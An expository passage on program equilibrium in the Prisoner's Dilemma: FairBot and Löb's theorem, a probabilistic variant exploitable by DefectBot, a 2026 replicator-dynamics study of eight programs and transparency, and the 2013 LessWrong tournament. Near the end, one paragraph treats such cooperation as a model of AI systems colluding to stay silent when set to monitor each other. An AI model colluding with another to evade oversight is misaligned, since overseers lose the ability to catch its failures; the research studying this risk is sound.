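A commenter extended Kumar's theorem to unreliable agents. If the theory assigns each of three agents a probability above 0.9 of cooperating when that agent's condition holds, it assigns a probability above 0.7 to all three cooperating. Demski observed that this is a weaker kind of result because it concerns the agents' estimates. Whether they actually cooperate, he noted, depends on how good those estimates are.

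Even if the probabilistic lemma were correct, a more serious problem would remain. Kumar described his agents' strategy as "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors", but their condition for cooperating does not guarantee this. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever B(B(E) → E) holds, and its opponent is DefectBot.

1. The theory proves ¬E, since DefectBot defects.
2. By the axiom about refutable sentences, it proves that E has probability 0, and therefore ¬B(E).
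3. It therefore proves B(E) → E, because the first part is false.
4. By the first assumption, it proves B(B(E) → E).
5. The agent cooperates and gets −1.

The corresponding argument in PA stops at step 2, because PA cannot prove that E is unprovable. A reasoner that knows its own probabilities does not have this limitation, so Payor's condition no longer protects it from exploitation.

An agent could instead cooperate only when it assigns a high probability to its opponent's cooperation. That would be safer if the agent's estimates were good, but two such agents could both defect because each correctly expects the other to. Löb's theorem rules out this outcome for FairBots.

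Demski conjectured in 2023 that some translation of the lemma would hold for many theories of self-referential probability. As of 2025, he had not found a general decision procedure based on the probabilistic generalization. The May 2026 version of LessWrong's page *Payor's Lemma* still describes that generalization as a possibility.

Levine suggests logical induction as an approach to uncertain reasoning about programs. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day, so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Its probabilities for provable sentences approach 1 over time, so Demski's first assumption holds only in the limit, and a proof of cooperation would have to track the day on which each agent decides. A logical inductor also learns approximately what probabilities it assigns.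 It would learn that it assigns a low probability to mutual cooperation with DefectBot, so an agent that used Payor's condition would still cooperate with DefectBot.

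## Proof-based programs in a mixed population

No program does best against every opponent, but one can choose a fixed set of programs, work out how each plays against the others, and ask which ones players would choose. Duclaux and colleagues did this for eight programs in November 2026, using match results they had proved in Lean.

### Eight programs and their payoffs

The set contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBotₖ (which they call DupocBot), its mirror image CUPODₖ, and four programs that run the opponent's code instead of searching for proofs:

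- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. The announcement of a 2013 contest on LessWrong, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave the same rule as its sample entry.
- DBot runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, the program that copies its opponent.

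The table gives the payoff to the program named on the left, for large k.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | FairBotₖ | CUPODₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
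| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| FairBotₖ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| CUPODₖ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

FairBotₖ's matches with DBot and EBot are among the undecided pairs, because FairBotₖ would have to prove that a search fails. The table is based on the assumption that no such proof fits within FairBotₖ's budget.

### The equilibria

Each player now chooses a program, or a probability for each of the eight. Duclaux and colleagues enumerated the Nash equilibria of this game in exact arithmetic and found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can build all the others by mixing. They fall into three groups:

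| Chance of mutual cooperation | Extreme equilibria | What either player can choose | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | FairBotₖ; or 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 FairBotₖ; or 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 FairBotₖ; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 FairBotₖ | 2 |
| 11/18 | 1 | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 3/2 |
| 0 | 4 | DefectBot; or 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 0 |

In the first group, either player can use any of the four choices, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.

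Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBotₖ with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. The 1/9 bound follows from the payoff table. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and FairBotₖ with the remaining probability f.

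1. An opponent who switches to DefectBot gets 3c. This must not exceed 2, so c is at most 2/3.
2. An opponent who switches to OBot gets 2c + 3t. This must not exceed 2 either, so t is at most two thirds of 1 − c.
3. FairBotₖ therefore has at least a third of 1 − c. Since 1 − c is at least 1/3, f is at least 1/9.

FairBotₖ protects the other two programs because neither DefectBot nor OBot gets anything from it.

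### Which programs spread

The list of equilibria does not show which ones players would reach, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. In this model, programs meet at random, and each program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the average for the whole population.

They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, and all ended in full cooperation. FairBotₖ survived every time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived with it in 955 runs, only TitForTatBot did in 30, and only CooperateBot did in 7. In the other 8 runs, only FairBotₖ remained. These three programs always cooperate with one another, so once the other programs have died out, they all earn 2 and their shares stop changing.

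Mutual defection does not last in these runs because FairBotₖ can spread among DefectBots. Against a DefectBot, FairBotₖ scores 0, the same as another DefectBot would, but it scores 2 against a copy of itself. Even a small share of FairBots therefore earns slightly more than average.

DefectBot, DBot and EBot can each easily invade a population of only CooperateBots, since they get 3 against its members, who get 2 against each other. OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots in the same way. No program in the library gets more than 2 against FairBotₖ.

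However, replicator dynamics includes no new arrivals, so a program that has died out never returns. If chance or newcomers changed the final mixture, the share of CooperateBots could rise above 2/3, and DefectBot would then have an advantage again.

### How much depends on the list of programs

The researchers repeated the analysis with three other libraries. Removing CUPODₖ changed nothing important. Adding two "troll" programs, one that defects only against CUPODₖ's exact code and one that defects only against FairBotₖ's, lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. DefectBot gets 3 from the second troll while FairBotₖ gets 0, so FairBotₖ can become very rare before the troll dies out. After that, FairBotₖ gains only when it meets its own copy. If its share were one in a billion and only DefectBots and OBots remained, it would need about 500 million units of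 model time to become common. Of the 1,000 populations, 23 were still at full defection after a billion units.

CIMCICₖ cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It acts like FairBotₖ against all eight original programs, but its code does not trigger the troll. With CIMCICₖ and its mirror image added, for a total of twelve programs, every population again reached full cooperation.

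They also reversed the assumption about the undecided pairs, so that FairBotₖ cooperates with DBot and EBot. This produced two additional partly cooperative equilibria. Full cooperation was reached in 95.9% of populations, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation stopped.

Duclaux and colleagues did not use a larger library, because adding strictly dominated programs leaves the equilibria unchanged. But some of the missing programs are not dominated. For example, PrudentBot with a larger budget for its second check gets 3 from CooperateBot, 2 from FairBotₖ and 0 from TitForTatBot, which detects that PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. Against the mixture above it would average 2 + c − 2t, which is more than 2 whenever CooperateBot is over twice as common as TitForTatBot. If this program were added, many of the cooperative mixtures would no longer be equilibria, though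 FairBotₖ on its own still would be.

### Programs that only partly know their opponent

In most real settings, one agent cannot read another's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a probability distribution over the eight possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. A *transparency map* determines which distribution a program receives for each actual opponent.

The mixed-population version of FairBotₖ searches, for each possible opponent, for a proof that this opponent would cooperate with it. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least a threshold α, a number between 0 and 1 called its *caution*.

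This version is exploitable. Suppose α is 0.8 and the distribution assigns probability 0.85 to CooperateBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. The program cooperates, and gets −1 if the opponent is DefectBot. Each proof also assumes that the opponent knows exactly which program it is facing, but the real opponent has only a probability distribution too.

The researchers used two kinds of transparency map. Both give more probability to programs that resemble the real opponent. One compares the programs' actions against the eight programs, and the other compares the structure of their code. *Transparency* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that one random draw from the distribution would remove. At 0 the draw gives no information about the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent. The researchers varied transparency in steps of 0.01.

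With caution 0.8 and the map based on actions, every equilibrium is mutual defection at transparency 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Other levels of caution show similar jumps:

| Caution | Transparency needed, map based on actions | Transparency needed, map based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
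| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these values, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the map based on actions, where they cycle. Under the other assumption about the undecided pairs, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but it also appears and disappears at lower levels. The researchers therefore claim a single threshold only under their main assumption.

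The jump is sudden partly because each program either cooperates or defects depending on whether a sum reaches α, so a small change in the probabilities can reverse its action. The exact thresholds are also specific to these programs. The real opponent is always the most probable one in the distribution, so a program that assumed it was facing the most probable opponent would be right at any transparency above 0, but no program in the library does this.

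Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result that does not depend on the library. If each player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants, mutual defection is the only outcome when each player chooses a single program. For example, testing a program on sample inputs gives no protection if the program can tell the real match from a test.

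Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation between programs as a possible model of collusion between AI systems. Some proposals for keeping AI systems safe have one system criticise or monitor another. If each system would gain by reporting the other but both would do better if neither reported, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means that both stay silent. On this reading, it may be safer to limit what such systems can learn about one another. Duclaux and colleagues expect more transparency to lead to more collusion in advanced language models too, but they did not test any, and they say that much work remains to connect their small programs with large neural networks.

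### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen ran the LessWrong contest, which received 21 programs written in a dialect of Lisp. He reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) that the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. The winner, with 39 points, defected about 80% of the time.

Each pair played only once, so luck mattered. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 28 and 26. When a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, the winner fell to third place on average. The new leader cooperated only with CooperateBots, and the runner-up defected against everyone, although its programmer had meant it to copy its opponent.

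The opponents were very different from those in the 2026 simulations, which the results seem to contradict. Nearly all the programs that cooperated with the runner-up would also have cooperated with a DefectBot, so defecting scored well. Many entries predicted an opponent's move by running its code, which fails when a random program cooperates in the trial run and defects in the match. A variant of PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated certain opponents. FairBotₖ would have defected against the random programs, because there is no proof that they cooperate.

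One commenter wanted a tournament with several generations, in which programs would have to do well against other successful programs. Replicator dynamics does this, but FairBotₖ wins among the eight programs of 2026 even without it. If each program played every program once, including a copy of itself, FairBotₖ would score 15, TitForTatBot 13 and DefectBot 6.

### Does any of this apply outside the model?

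Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They answered "no, not yet", because the results rely on perfectly reliable exchange of source code and extremely long computations. People can read each other in this way only slightly. Governments and corporations may be a closer match, but Barasz and colleagues did not think the theorems applied straightforwardly to them either. In their view, the results show that a better approach to decision theory is possible but do not show that it is practical.

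Reliable code matters because a proof applies only to the program it describes. If a player shows one program and runs another, FairBotₖ can prove that the first cooperates and still get −1 when the second defects.

The time spent searching might be easier to reduce, since checking a proof is much quicker than finding one. A commenter on the 2013 results suggested that programmers submit proofs about their own programs for the organisers to check. This works well for a claim such as "I always cooperate". It is harder for a claim to cooperate with anyone who makes a suitable claim in return, and the commenter thought that the players would have to agree on the wording of such a claim beforehand.

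Lin and colleagues instead have agents write their strategies as ordinary source code and use a language model to interpret it, because a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another agent usually cannot make sense of. They report that this works in several simple coordination games and in a game where agents gather food together. But a language model can misread a program, so this method lacks the guarantee that a proof gives FairBotₖ.

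In a forum discussion, one participant compared several variants of FairBot and raised a more basic doubt about what the mathematics shows. Another replied that this misunderstood the mathematics and that Löbian cooperation points to a deep principle. The critic accepted the theorems but denied that they bear on real-world questions, and gave an example. Alice promises to cooperate if she knows you will cooperate, and otherwise to defect. Bob promises to defect if he knows you will defect, and otherwise to cooperate. The critic would rather play against Bob, and thought two Bobs would cooperate more often than two Alices.

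Alice is like FairBotₖ and Bob is like CUPODₖ. The payoff table supports the preference for Bob, since FairBotₖ gets 3 from CUPODₖ and only 2 from its own copy. For very small k, two CUPODs cooperate and two FairBots defect, as the critic expects of people. The theorems contradict the critic's expectation about two Bobs only when k is large. Whether people or institutions reason about one another thoroughly enough to resemble programs with a large k is an empirical question.

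The critic also considered someone who promises to cooperate if they know the other will cooperate, and to defect if they know the other will defect. For large k, two programs with this rule cooperate if they look for a proof of cooperation first, and defect if they look for a proof of defection first. A promise in ordinary language leaves this order unspecified.
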